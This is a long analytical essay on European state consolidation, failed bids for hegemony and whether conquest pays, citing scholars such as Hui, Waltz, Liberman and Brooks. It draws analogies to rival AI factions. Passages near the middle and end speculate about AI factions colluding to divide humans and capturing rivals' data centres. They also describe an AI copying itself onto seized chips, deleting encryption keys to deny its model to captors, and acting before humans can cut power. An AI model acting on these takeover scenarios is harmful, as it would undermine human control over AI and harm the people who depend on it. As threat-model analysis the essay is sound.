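Conquest eliminated many states. Castile conquered the emirate of Granada in 1492, and Russia conquered the khanates of Kazan and Astrakhan, remnants of the Mongol Empire, in the 1550s.

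Marriage and inheritance removed other states without a war. The marriage of Ferdinand of Aragon and Isabella of Castile in 1469 led to a union of their crowns, and the Habsburgs gained much of their early empire through similar matches. Inheritance could also increase the number of states. Two brothers divided the German county of Nassau in 1255, and one of the halves split into three in 1303. Dynasties stopped dividing their lands only as they adopted the rule that the eldest son inherits everything. Even then, a ruler who inherited a second kingdom often had to leave its laws and parliament alone, and so drew less from it than a conqueror could. England and Scotland shared a monarch from 1603 but kept separate parliaments until 1707.

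In Germany, the largest group of small states disappeared under Napoleon, mostly without being defeated in battle. France had annexed the German lands west of the Rhine, and the princes who lost territory there wanted compensation. In 1803, under French and Russian pressure, the Holy Roman Empire's assembly compensated them by abolishing more than a hundred territories, including almost all the church principalities and all but six of the free cities. In 1806 Napoleon drew the larger southern and western states into a league under his protection and let them absorb many of their small neighbours, and the emperor dissolved the empire. The powers that later defeated Napoleon kept most of these changes, and the German Confederation they founded in 1815 had about 39 members.

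The small German states had survived partly because the empire's laws and the rivalry among their larger neighbours protected them. Once the larger powers agreed on how to divide them, the small states' wealth did little to save them.

National unification then removed most of the remaining states in Germany and Italy. Piedmont absorbed the other Italian states between 1859 and 1870, by war and popular votes. Prussia annexed Hanover and three other German states after its victory in 1866, and most of the rest joined the new German Empire by treaty in 1871. Bavaria's terms let it keep its own king.

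By Abramson's count, Europe lost 48 states in the three centuries before 1790. It then lost about 185 in the next hundred years, if about 30 were left in 1890. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions, but it makes the decline Tilly described look much less steady. The number of small states changed slowly for centuries, then collapsed within a few generations when the arrangements that had protected them broke down.

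### Why Europe did not become one state

Geography partly explains why consolidation stopped. China is more mountainous than Europe, with about a third of its traditional farming heartland above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe. But *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) argues that the position of the mountains matters more than their extent. China's lie mostly to the south and west of its northern plain, whereas Europe's separate its fertile regions. Spain, Italy, France and Britain each grew from a defensible core of roughly similar size. By the time one state had subdued its own region, others had done the same in theirs, so it faced fewer but much stronger opponents. Coalitions of these opponents defeated every ruler who tried to go further.

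Rulers could also gain by leaving one another in place. Acharya and Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, model the system of recognised borders as a cartel. If two rulers compete to govern the same district, its people can play one off against the other and pay less tax. If the rulers agree on a border and respect it, each can collect more tax.

AI factions could treat humans in the same way. An agreement that assigned each country or industry to one faction would remove much of the humans' leverage. The order would still be multipolar, since no faction would have conquered or merged with another. Preserving human leverage would therefore require watching for collusion among the factions as well as for one faction becoming dominant.

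The number of states rose again in the twentieth century because the Habsburg, Ottoman and Russian empires collapsed during or after the First World War, and the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up in the 1990s. The chance that two random points in Europe lay in the same state had stayed above 30 per cent through the nineteenth century. It fell to about 22 per cent between the world wars and to 17 per cent after the Soviet and Yugoslav collapses, about as low as in the early seventeenth century.

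Nationalism had helped to unite Germans and Italians, but it gave Czechs, Poles and many others a reason to leave the empires that ruled them. Tilly's mechanism does not explain this reversal, because it concerns how states acquire land and revenue and has little to do with whether their subjects feel they belong. The growing rejection of conquest after 1945 also made it safer to be a small state. But more states did not mean more great powers. The Soviet collapse turned one state into fifteen and reduced the number of superpowers from two to one.

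### Italy's five powers

Around 1200, northern and central Italy had two or three hundred self-governing cities, known as communes. The stronger ones absorbed the weaker, as Venice did with Padua and Verona in 1405 and Florence with Pisa in 1406. By the middle of the fifteenth century, five powers dominated the peninsula: Milan, Venice, Florence, Naples and the Papal States. Smaller states such as Ferrara, Mantua and Siena lay between them.

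Florence was militarily weaker than Milan or Venice, but it was rich and could choose between them. For decades it had sided with Venice to contain Milan. When the mercenary commander Francesco Sforza seized Milan in 1450, Cosimo de' Medici, who informally controlled Florence's government, judged that Venice had become the greater danger and backed Sforza. Venice and Naples then went to war with Milan and Florence. The war was costly and indecisive, and Venice had a strong reason to end it after the Ottomans captured Constantinople in 1453, because it had possessions in the eastern Mediterranean to protect. Milan and Venice made peace at Lodi in April 1454.

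That August, Milan, Venice and Florence formed a defensive league for 25 years, and Naples and the pope joined early in 1455. Members of this Italic League promised to defend one another's Italian territory against any attacker and to keep troops ready. The promise had exceptions from the start. For example, King Alfonso of Naples refused to extend it to Genoa because he was fighting the Genoese and meant to continue.

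The five also came to keep permanent ambassadors at one another's courts. Earlier envoys had usually travelled to settle a particular matter and then gone home. A resident ambassador could report continually on which mercenary captains his hosts were hiring and whose agents were visiting the court, so a hostile alliance was harder to prepare in secret. Sforza had kept a resident ambassador in Florence since 1446, before he ruled Milan.

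Two wars tested the arrangement. In 1478 conspirators including the Pazzi, a family of Florentine bankers, murdered Cosimo's grandson Giuliano and wounded his brother Lorenzo. Pope Sixtus IV had wanted the Medici out of power, and when the plot failed he and King Ferrante of Naples attacked Florence. Florence's allies, Milan and Venice, sent little help. With the war going badly, Lorenzo sailed to Naples at the end of 1479 and persuaded Ferrante to make peace. The pope came to terms only after Ottoman troops landed at Otranto, in southern Italy, in the summer of 1480.

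In 1482 Venice attacked Ferrara with the pope's support. Naples, Milan and Florence defended Ferrara. The pope became alarmed at how much Venice stood to gain and changed sides before the end of the year. Venice kept a strip of Ferrara's land under the peace of 1484, but Ferrara survived.

All five powers survived both wars. The league's formal guarantee did little, since its own members were the aggressors. The balance held because governments could see who was gaining and quickly switched sides, which is close to what Waltz would predict. Luck helped too, because Florence might have fared much worse if Ferrante had refused to negotiate.

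### The French invasion of 1494

The next crisis began as a family quarrel. Ludovico Sforza ruled Milan in the name of his nephew Gian Galeazzo, the lawful duke, who was by then a grown man. The duke's wife, a granddaughter of King Ferrante of Naples, wanted her relatives there to help her husband take power. Lorenzo de' Medici, who had tried to keep Milan and Naples on good terms, died in 1492, and his son Piero leaned towards Naples. Ludovico feared isolation, so he encouraged Charles VIII of France to pursue an old French claim to the Neapolitan throne.

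Italian states had invited a French claimant to Naples before. In 1453 Florence and Milan brought in René of Anjou, who went home within months without changing much. But France had grown far stronger since then. Its kings had expelled the English from almost all their French lands and gained the duchy of Burgundy, Provence and Brittany.

Charles bought off England, Spain and the Habsburgs with money and territory, then crossed the Alps in September 1494 with at least 25,000 men and siege guns that were much easier to move than Italian ones. Piero handed over Florence's main fortresses without a fight, and the Florentines expelled him for it. Venice stayed neutral, the pope let the army pass through Rome, and Charles entered Naples in February 1495.

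The others combined only then. In March, Milan, Venice and the pope formed a league with Spain and Maximilian, the Habsburg ruler of the Holy Roman Empire. Charles fought his way home that summer, and most of his garrisons in Naples soon surrendered. The Italian powers had balanced successfully, if late, but they did not stay together. Florence had stayed out of the league because it hoped the French would help it recover Pisa, which had rebelled. In 1499 Venice helped the next French king, Louis XII, conquer Milan and received the city of Cremona in return. France and Spain agreed in 1500 to divide Naples, and within a few years Spain had all of it. By 1559 Spain ruled Milan as well, and no Italian state could challenge it.

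The five had failed to form a lasting alliance partly because France never threatened them all equally. Its kings claimed Naples and later Milan, and the other three could hope to profit. The Warring States had made similar calculations about Qin. To keep Ludovico from inviting Charles, the other powers would have had to protect him against Naples, which was one of the five. They also needed Spanish troops to help drive out the French, and the Spanish stayed in Italy afterward.

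The size of the outsider made each defection much more dangerous. Suppose that three of the five powers have a strength of 3 and the other two have 2, for a total of 13. If one strong power attacks with another as its ally, the remaining three still outmatch them by 7 to 6, so the balance can survive any single defection among its own members. An outsider with a strength of 8 would lose to all five together, but if one of the strong powers joined it, they would outmatch the other four by 11 to 10.

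Waltz could reply that the balance did not fail but became part of a larger one, in which France and Spain checked each other. This reply preserves his theory, but Milan and Naples still lost their independence. Larger powers later displaced Europe's great powers in a similar way. Von Friedeburg explains in *State Forms and State Systems in Modern Europe* (2010) that five states dominated the continent from the eighteenth century until the world wars destroyed their position. The Soviet Union, which was partly outside Europe, and the United States, which was wholly outside it, then took their place.

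### Larger entrants among AI factions

Several AI factions could balance one another as well as the five Italian powers did and still be unprepared for a newcomer. A government might deploy far more computing power than any of them controlled, or a developer might train a much more capable model. France took about four decades to recover from its wars with England and threaten Italy, but a new AI system could take only months to train, and the existing factions might not learn of it until it was running.

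Italy's governments had warning, since diplomats reported on Charles's preparations well before he marched. They lacked an agreement that each would still want to keep when the first victim was a rival. Better monitoring would give AI factions more warning, but they would also need such an agreement. It would have to cover newcomers explicitly, penalize any faction that helped one, and be settled before any faction had a newcomer to invite.

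Humans could end up in Ludovico's position. If the existing factions offered them poor terms, they would be tempted to build or support a stronger AI that promised better ones. Ludovico at first got what he wanted, becoming duke of Milan in his own right when his nephew died in October 1494, while the French were marching south. Five years later the French took the duchy from him, and he eventually died in a French prison.

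## Why every bid to dominate Europe failed

France and Spain ended the independence of the Italian states, and each later alarmed the rest of Europe. According to Prospect's *The 500 year war*, the historian Brendan Simms sees the contests from the sixteenth century to Hitler's time as one long struggle, fought mainly over Germany, to decide whether a single power would control Europe. But the contenders differed a good deal in how close they came to succeeding and in what stopped them.

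### The Habsburgs

Charles V owed most of his power to inheritance. By 1519 he held Spain and its American colonies, the Low Countries, Naples and Austria, and the German princes had elected him emperor. In 1525 his army captured the French king, Francis I, at Pavia. Francis won his freedom by promising to give up Burgundy and his Italian claims, then broke the promise and formed a league with the pope, Venice, Florence and Milan. He later allied with the Ottoman sultan, whose army had besieged Vienna in 1529. Charles beat the German Protestant princes in 1547, but five years later some of them joined France and nearly caught him at Innsbruck. He soon abdicated and split his lands between his brother and his son, Philip II of Spain.

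Philip could not subdue the Dutch, whose revolt began in the 1560s, and his fleet failed to invade England in 1588. In the 1590s he sent his army from the Netherlands into France to keep a Protestant off the throne, which gave the Dutch time to recover.

Hui blames these failures largely on self-weakening expedients such as hiring mercenaries and borrowing. Mercenary contractors wanted monthly payment, but taxes came in slowly, and lenders demanded control of future taxes, often for years ahead. Philip II of Spain stopped paying his creditors four times. Unpaid Habsburg troops sacked Rome in 1527 and Antwerp in 1576, and the sack of Antwerp briefly united the loyal Dutch provinces with the rebels.

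France might have exploited this, but it had the same weakness. Charles VII had created Europe's first standing army in 1445 and raised taxes sharply, which Hui regards as the beginning of self-strengthening. But he also kept mercenaries in the infantry and continued to sell offices. His successors relied on these easier methods when they invaded Italy in 1494, and later kings found them hard to give up because they could not take back an office without compensating its owner. For much of the sixteenth century, neither side could decisively defeat the other.

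The Habsburgs came closest to controlling Germany in 1629, during the Thirty Years' War. Emperor Ferdinand II had crushed a revolt in Bohemia, and Albrecht von Wallenstein, who raised armies for him on contract, had driven back the Danes and reached the Baltic. Ferdinand then ordered Protestants to return all the church land they had taken since 1552, which frightened even princes who had stayed loyal. The Catholic princes also feared Wallenstein's army, and made Ferdinand dismiss him in 1630. Sweden landed an army that summer, and France, although Catholic, helped pay for it. After the Habsburgs recovered and beat the Swedes in 1634, France entered the war itself. Revolts in Catalonia and Portugal crippled Spain from 1640, and the peace of 1648 left the German princes free to make their own alliances.

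### Louis XIV

Louis XIV had the largest army in Europe. In 1672 he attacked the Dutch, with England as his ally, and occupied much of their country within weeks. The Dutch saved Amsterdam by flooding the land in front of it. England left the war in 1674, by which time Spain, the emperor and several German princes were fighting on the Dutch side. In 1688 Louis sent his army into the Rhineland, which made it safe for the Dutch leader, William of Orange, to take his own troops to England. There he overthrew James II, a king friendly to France, and England spent most of the next 25 years at war with Louis.

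Louis's best chance came in 1700, when the last Habsburg king of Spain left his whole empire to Louis's grandson Philip. England, the Dutch and Austria went to war over the inheritance. By 1709 they had beaten France so badly that Louis offered to abandon Philip, but they also demanded that he help drive Philip out, and he refused. Two years later the Austrian candidate for the Spanish throne unexpectedly inherited Austria as well. Since his victory would now have reunited most of Charles V's lands, Britain deserted its allies and settled with France in 1713. Philip kept Spain and its colonies but lost Milan, Naples and the southern Netherlands, and gave up his claim to the French throne. The coalition checked one potential hegemon and broke up before it could create another, which is about as close as Europe came to behaving as Waltz describes.

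### Napoleon and the states that joined him

The French Revolution ended most of the stopgap measures that had hampered earlier kings. The new government conscripted its citizens, taxed them directly and promoted officers on merit, so its armies were larger, fought better and cost less. Hui thinks that by 1810 Napoleon was on the verge of unifying Europe by conquest, as Qin had unified China.

From 1793 Britain organised one coalition after another against France. Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, and Austria in 1797. Austria rejoined the war in 1799 and lost at Marengo and Hohenlinden in 1800. In 1805 it joined Britain and Russia in a third coalition, which Napoleon broke at Austerlitz that December. He destroyed the Prussian army at Jena in 1806 and beat the Russians at Friedland in 1807. Tsar Alexander I then made peace at Tilsit and agreed to join a trade blockade of Britain, which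 had almost no allies left.

In *Balancing, Stability, and War*, Rosecrance and Lo (1996) argue that Napoleon threatened the international system as much as the Soviet Union later did, yet other states balanced only against the Soviet Union. They think he kept states out of coalitions by combining threats with rewards. In *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, Whiteneck (2001) replies that most states gave up only after France had beaten them. Whiteneck lists ten times a state left a British-led coalition between 1793 and 1807. Defeat, invasion or the threat of invasion explains eight. The other two followed a quarrel over Poland and the whims of Tsar Paul.

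This is convincing for Austria, which went back to war in 1809 and lost again, but less so for some of the others. Bavaria allied with France before Austerlitz and came out of the war a kingdom with more land. Prussia stayed neutral that autumn, then accepted Hanover, the British king's German territory, from Napoleon. Alexander used his peace with France to take Finland from Sweden. Defeat explains why many states stopped fighting, but some also profited from Napoleon's success, as Schweller would expect.

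Fear of neighbours gave land powers another reason not to resist a potential hegemon. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that a land power that resists uses up forces it may need against its neighbours, who may also side with the hegemon. Joining the hegemon protects it from those neighbours but makes hegemony more likely. Austria and Prussia had been rivals since 1740, so each had to consider what the other would do while its own army was fighting France.

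Whiteneck thinks that active British help made it worthwhile for continental states to join coalitions against France, and illustrates this with a simple game. France chooses whether to reward a continental state or threaten it, and the state chooses whether to join a coalition. France does better by threatening whatever the state does, so the state only needs to compare its two outcomes under threat. On a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), without British help it gets 1 if it joins and 2 if it stays out. With British money, ships and troops, it gets 4 if it joins and 1 if it stays out. The game explains why states kept returning to British-led coalitions, but joining is worth 4 only if British help is enough to defeat France. In 1805 and 1809, British money persuaded Austria to fight but did not save it from defeat.

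Napoleon's position began to collapse when he turned on his allies. In 1808 he deposed the king of Spain and put his own brother on the throne. Disbanded Spanish soldiers became guerrillas, and a British army fought beside them. In 1812 he invaded Russia, which had stopped enforcing his blockade, with about 600,000 men. His allies supplied half of them. Qin had raised as many men from its own population to fight Chu, although Hui estimates that France may have had more people than all the Warring States combined.

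Most of the army Napoleon led into Russia in 1812 never came back. Prussia had contributed troops to the invasion, but it changed sides early in 1813. Austria followed in August, and Bavaria in October, just before the allies beat him at Leipzig. He could still have kept his throne by accepting a smaller France, but he held out for better terms. In March 1814 Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Allied troops entered Paris by the end of the month.

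Hui points out that Napoleon could not slaughter defeated armies as Qin had, because he needed their soldiers. Prussia, Austria and Russia were therefore able to rebuild their armies, which they used against him. Most of the states he conquered also had weaker administrations than those Qin absorbed, which made them harder to govern. France's methods were so new that they frightened everyone from the start, whereas Qin had only improved on what its neighbours already did. Meanwhile, Britain could borrow cheaply because its own officials collected the taxes that repaid the loans, so Hui counts its borrowing as self-strengthening. On this view, losing control of their own revenue did more to ruin the Habsburgs than debt itself.

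### Germany in 1914 and under Hitler

Historians still dispute whether Germany went to war in 1914 to dominate Europe or because it feared Russia. Victory would probably have let it dominate the continent either way. The German army came within about 30 miles of Paris that September before French and British troops stopped it on the Marne. In March 1918 Russia's new Bolshevik government gave up Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic lands, and Germany moved troops west for a final offensive. The offensive failed, and by November about two million American soldiers had reached France.

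Germany had brought the United States into the war a year earlier by ordering its submarines to sink neutral ships without warning. Its leaders knew the risk but expected to starve Britain into surrender first. They decided this in January 1917, two months before the revolution that began Russia's collapse. If they had waited, they might have fought a weakened France and Britain without facing an American army.

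Hitler came at least as close to dominating Europe as Napoleon had. In 1940 Germany beat France in six weeks, leaving Britain as the only great power still fighting Germany, while the Soviet Union sold the Germans grain and oil. Hitler attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. That December, with his army stalled outside Moscow, he declared war on the United States. Soviet troops did most of the fighting that destroyed the German army. They relied on factories that their government had moved far to the east, and on American trucks and food.

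### How far coalitions explain the failures

All these contenders faced coalitions, as Waltz would expect. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) tested how regular this pattern was over five centuries in Europe and in the global maritime system, where navies and trade mattered most. It examined how often great powers allied against the leading state, how large those alliances were, and how both changed as power became more concentrated.

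European states often balanced against one another, but *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), an earlier paper by Levy and Thompson, found that they did so systematically only when the leading land power was approaching hegemony. At sea, coalitions against the leader became rarer and smaller as power became more concentrated, and states allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this was because sea powers such as Britain cared more about access to markets than about taking land from other great powers.

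These results explain why every contender on land met organised resistance, but they explain less well why each one lost. States that form a coalition are balancing even if they are defeated, and Napoleon defeated several coalitions. A count of alliances also does not easily show whether states combined because they feared the leading state's strength or because it had already attacked them. Prussia did not go to war with Napoleon until autumn 1806, and the Soviet Union did not fight Hitler until he invaded it.

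### Help from outside the continent

The German historian Ludwig Dehio argued in *The Precarious Balance* that the states in the middle of Europe could not have stopped these contenders without powers on the edges, which brought in resources from beyond the continent. Ottoman armies drained Habsburg resources, England paid for continental wars out of its overseas trade, Russia drew on lands stretching into Asia, and finally the United States added the resources of another continent. Dehio thought that Europe's balance depended on ever larger counterweights of this kind, until the last one displaced the European powers. Larger outsiders had ruined Italy's five powers much sooner.

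Dehio's explanation fits Napoleon and Germany best. It is weaker for the sixteenth century, when the contender, Spain, had the richer overseas empire. American silver supplied perhaps a fifth to a quarter of Philip II's revenue late in his reign. France, which did most to defeat Spain after 1635, relied mainly on its own population. Outside resources helped whoever could reach them, so they protected the balance only when the contender could not seize them or cut them off.

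Water and distance usually decided whether a state could hold out against an invader. Mountains gave Spain and Italy some protection, but Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also describe a plain that runs from France through the Low Countries and Germany to Poland. Armies crossed parts of it in all these wars, and states on it could fall within weeks, as Prussia did in 1806 and the Netherlands in 1940. The Channel helped to save England from Philip II, Napoleon and Hitler, while Russia's size wore down the armies that invaded it. In China, by contrast, none of Qin's six rivals lay across a sea, and no great power from outside the Warring States helped them.

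Water protected Britain only because contenders had other enemies on land. Frendem points out that land powers can seldom afford a navy strong enough to threaten an island, since they must spend so much on armies to face one another. A strong alliance between them can overcome this limit, so an offshore power tries to keep them apart by promising support to some and threatening others. Frendem calls this "divide and deter", and finds that offshore powers need to do more only when it fails. If Napoleon had subdued the continent for good, he could have spent far more on ships, and the Channel would have protected Britain much less.

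Britain's position also had a drawback. Whiteneck notes that it could not land an army large enough to face France alone, and that no naval power landed one on that scale until 1944. Britain needed Russia and the central European powers to do most of the fighting, and they relied on its money.

### Weak governments and avoidable errors

Hui's emphasis on weak administration explains the Habsburgs' failure well. It explains Louis XIV's fairly well, since he too borrowed heavily and sold offices. Napoleon had overcome much of this administrative weakness, although he inherited debts and had to rely on allies. Twentieth-century Germany had overcome nearly all of it. It conscripted millions of men and governed through its own officials, and under Hitler it was as ruthless as Qin. Hui answers that the opposition had also become stronger, which is true, but the explanation then rests mainly on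 the size and resources of the opposing coalition.

Some scholars think the contenders mostly defeated themselves. John Vasquez, for example, attributes Napoleon's fall to overexpansion rather than balancing. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule the whole system must eventually attack neutrals and followers, and can choose only when and in what order. Napoleon invaded Russia while still fighting in Spain, and Hitler invaded it with Britain undefeated, so each had a second enemy to face when the invasion failed.

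Qin also made serious mistakes. Its first invasion of Chu in the 220s BC failed, but no other state was by then strong enough to take advantage of the defeat. Qin recovered within a year and won with a much larger army. A comparable error destroyed Napoleon, largely because Britain and Russia could still exploit it. Errors and outside help together therefore explain the failed bids to dominate Europe better than either does alone.

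Luck may also have played a part. There were six bids, counting Charles V and Philip II as one and the Thirty Years' War as another. If each had a one-in-five chance of succeeding, independently of the others, all six would still fail about 26 per cent of the time, compared with less than 2 per cent if each had an even chance. This record is good evidence that any one bid was unlikely to succeed, but not that success was impossible.

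### A contest that spans the world

If AI factions fought over the whole world, no outside power could enter late with its strength intact, as the United States did in Europe. The nearest substitute would be resources that the leading faction could not reach. Early on, human governments might hold them, provided they still controlled power stations, chip factories and armed forces that did not depend on the factions' systems. Later, the only such resources left might be isolated data centres or stored copies of defeated AIs.

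Britain in 1807 shows how much such a reserve would need. It was safe from Napoleon's army, its trade and industry kept supporting the war while it was isolated, and it could pay defeated states on the continent to fight again. A sealed data centre might be just as hard to reach, but it would fall further behind the leader every month if it could not get new chips or improve its models. Like Britain, it might also be safe only while the leader was busy with nearer rivals.

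Napoleon's reluctant allies offer a more hopeful precedent for humans or for weaker factions. In 1808 he limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men, but Prussia kept its own officers and trained reserves, so it could turn on him five years later. A party forced to submit to a leading AI faction would have a similar chance only if it kept some forces and computing power that the leader did not run. The leader would have good reason to demand that its own copies run them. If the weaker party could negotiate, it should be more willing to give up income than control of those systems.

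Levy and Thompson's findings about sea powers point to another danger. A leading faction that sold useful services and claimed nobody's territory would look more like nineteenth-century Britain than Napoleonic France, and others might prefer to ally with it. States that tolerated Britain's naval lead took a limited risk, because its navy could not occupy Berlin or Moscow. But a faction whose systems already ran other countries' power grids and armies might turn its commercial lead into political control before anyone formed a coalition against it.

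## Whether conquest pays, and what AI would change

Qin came out of most of its conquests stronger, while the Habsburgs bankrupted themselves in wars they often won. Much of the dispute about whether balances last depends on this difference. If each conquest helps pay for the next, rivals can stop the conqueror only early on. The balance can survive considerable delay and buck-passing if conquests cost more than they bring in. Hui compares the costs of war to a high-yield investment when conquests pay and the gains accumulate. Most of the evidence on whether modern economies still offer conquerors such a return comes from the Second World War.

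### What Germany took from western Europe

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman concluded that a ruthless occupier can usually profit from an industrial society. He studied five occupations of such societies: Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland under France in 1923–24, Japan's empire, western Europe under the Nazis, and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. He argued that workers who grow no food of their own must work or starve, and that modern transport and communications help the police as much as the resistance. Liberman was challenging what he called the quagmire view, which many scholars held by the 1980s. On that view, the people of a conquered modern state would strike, sabotage machines and work slowly, and the conqueror would spend more on controlling them than it could take.

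France was the largest source of income. At the armistice talks in 1940, Germany demanded 400 million francs a day to cover the occupation, far more than it cost. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) puts the payments at 19.5 per cent of French GDP in 1940, when the occupation covered only part of the year, about 37 per cent in both 1941 and 1942, and 55.5 per cent in 1943. Adjusted for inflation, the total came to 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. After the First World War, the Allies expected reparations from Germany worth 83 per cent of a year's GDP, and Germany defaulted on them.

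Collecting the money took Germany little effort. The French central bank credited it to a German account, and the Germans used it to buy French goods at an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by half or more. The Vichy government had to raise the money through taxes, bonds and printing, so Germany needed no tax collectors of its own. French officials cooperated because they thought a peaceful seizure was better than a violent one. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, Occhino and colleagues concluded that this was probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

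Liberman estimates that Germany took a larger share of income from the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway than from France. Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. They attribute such differences to politics. People in occupied countries also hid part of what they produced, including about 20 to 25 per cent of Dutch farm output. Even so, money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs, and much of the French tribute went to the war against the Soviet Union, so one conquest helped pay for the next, as positive feedback requires.

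Liberman considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered industrial state is worth half as much as a committed ally. But he left out the cost of the fighting and the response of other states, and accepted that conquest usually does not pay once these are included. Germany beat France at little cost, then lost everything it had gained to the coalition that its conquests provoked. In *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of Liberman's book, Danchev asked whether conquest was paying in Bosnia or Chechnya. Liberman's argument, however, concerned richer societies, where there is more to take and the occupier has more ways to coerce people.

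### Why an advanced economy may be worth less to a conqueror

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, agrees with Liberman that the quagmire view is too simple, but doubts that Liberman's cases are typical. An occupier can exploit only a country it has already beaten, and people who surrender quickly may also resist little under occupation. France in 1940 fits this description. Britain might have been much harder to exploit, but Germany never invaded it, so it is missing from the evidence.

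The Soviet empire in eastern Europe is Liberman's only case after 1945, and his weakest. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war but little from its other satellites, and later it paid subsidies to keep them. RAND, a research institute, estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, with eastern Europe accounting for nearly two thirds of that. Liberman counts the satellites' spending on their own armies as a benefit to Moscow, and this spending exceeded the subsidies. Brooks replies that Moscow could not be sure these armies would fight for it after invading both Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

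Brooks's main argument is that changes in production have made conquering the most advanced economies less profitable. A conqueror could once seize farmland, ship machines home and see whether labourers were working. Much of the wealth in these economies now depends on what skilled people know. Some of them can leave, and the machines are less useful without them. Those who stay are hard to supervise, because a supervisor cannot easily tell whether an engineer is thinking about a problem or avoiding it, and closer supervision tends to reduce innovation. Investors also have reason to hold back, because a conqueror cannot credibly promise not to confiscate what they build.

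Production has also spread across borders. An invader that captured a country's car industry might once have gained nearly everything it needed to build a car, but now it might get only a gearbox factory, with the engines and body panels made elsewhere. It could build the missing factories or buy the parts, but both would cost money, and foreign customers would soon look for suppliers outside the war zone. Firms also increasingly develop technology together. IBM, Siemens and Toshiba, for example, formed an alliance in 1992 to share the cost of designing a new chip. An invader may therefore capture only part of a technology, and its attack may destroy foreign partners on which its own companies depend.

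Brooks does not think any of these changes is decisive alone. His argument also remains a deduction, because nobody has conquered a highly advanced economy since the changes took place. It is stronger against a conqueror that hopes to grow rich on its gains than against one that wants to use them in next year's campaign, because the damage to innovation builds up over years. Germany in 1942, for example, needed shells and lorries at once.

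### Conquest since 1945

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), counted 207 states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000. Sixty-six of them disappeared, 50 by force. Nearly all the violent deaths came before the end of the Second World War. Fazal found that states lying between two rivals were especially likely to die, because each rival feared the other would take them first. She attributes the decline after 1945 largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported.

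In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Dan Altman found that attempts to take part of a state remained much more common after 1945 than earlier research had suggested. Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large area. Later, it more often seized a small area with few inhabitants and no garrison, and tried to avoid a war. Altman had earlier counted 112 such land grabs since 1918, compared with 13 cases in which a state gained territory by publicly threatening another. These land grabs resemble Qin's early method of taking land piece by piece, but most modern ones have not led to another.

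Brooks's argument can explain only part of the decline. Oil in the ground is as easy to seize as it ever was, and Iraq overran Kuwait within days in August 1990. Iraq captured the oil wells, although Brooks notes that the money in Kuwait's banks had already been moved abroad electronically. It lost the wells because an American-led coalition drove it out about seven months later. The coalition balanced against Iraq, as Waltz would expect threatened states to do, although its leader was the strongest country in the world and Iraq was not close to dominating anyone but its neighbours.

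Nuclear weapons deter conquest more directly, because a country that can destroy an invader's cities does not have to be able to win the war. No province is worth losing Moscow or New York. Nobody has conquered a nuclear-armed state. But nuclear weapons are a poor defence of remote places, since a threat to risk national destruction over an uninhabited ridge is hard to believe. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India retook most of them without crossing the line. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had them.

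Most states have no nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence cannot explain their survival unless an ally protects them. It is hard to tell how much of the rest of the decline in conquest comes from norms, alliances or lower profits, because all three changed at roughly the same time. If states stopped conquering one another mainly because skilled workers are hard to exploit, conquest could become profitable again for a state that can replace those workers with AI. If they stopped mainly because of deterrence, whether the decline lasts would depend on whether rivals could still retaliate.

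### What an AI faction would have to absorb

An AI faction would gain little from land itself. Goldstein notes that AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians. They do need computers, so a rival's data centres and the factories that make its chips are obvious targets. Another is the rival's trained model, a file of numbers that anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run. The usual drawbacks of conquest apply differently to these targets than to land.

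Breaking into a rival's computers could cost much less than invading a country. If the attempt fails, the attacker may lose only the use of the software flaw it exploited, because the rival will repair it. But even if the attacker takes control of a data centre's software, people can still cut the power, and a government can send soldiers. The attacker therefore needs to protect the site or finish what it wants to do there before anyone intervenes. The government may also treat the attack as an act of war, and the attacker could then lose facilities elsewhere.

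*Destruction.* Armies have long wrecked what they could not keep. When German troops moved into the unoccupied part of France in November 1942, the French navy sank most of its own fleet at Toulon. An AI faction could do the same faster. If it stored its model encrypted, deleting the key would make every captured copy useless. Wrecking its chips would take longer, but the faction could prepare for that. Chip factories are especially fragile because they need extremely clean air, pure chemicals and machines that only a few companies can service. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

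A state's power declines with distance, a pattern the economist Kenneth Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. If an army lost a tenth of its remaining strength every 500 kilometres, it would have only 59 per cent left after 2,500. A copy of an AI system sent the same distance arrives complete, often within minutes or hours, and the English Channel would not obstruct it. Distance would still matter for guards, spare parts and electricity, so a faction might be able to attack anywhere long before it could hold what it took.

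*Resistance.* A faction that captures chips can erase whatever they were running and load copies of itself, provided that its software works on that type of chip and nobody has hidden sabotage in the hardware. It therefore avoids the central problem in both Liberman's book and the quagmire view, which is getting a conquered population to cooperate. Capturing a chip factory would still raise that problem as long as the factory needs human engineers, who could leave, make deliberate mistakes or work carelessly. Brooks's points about supervising skilled workers would then apply in full.

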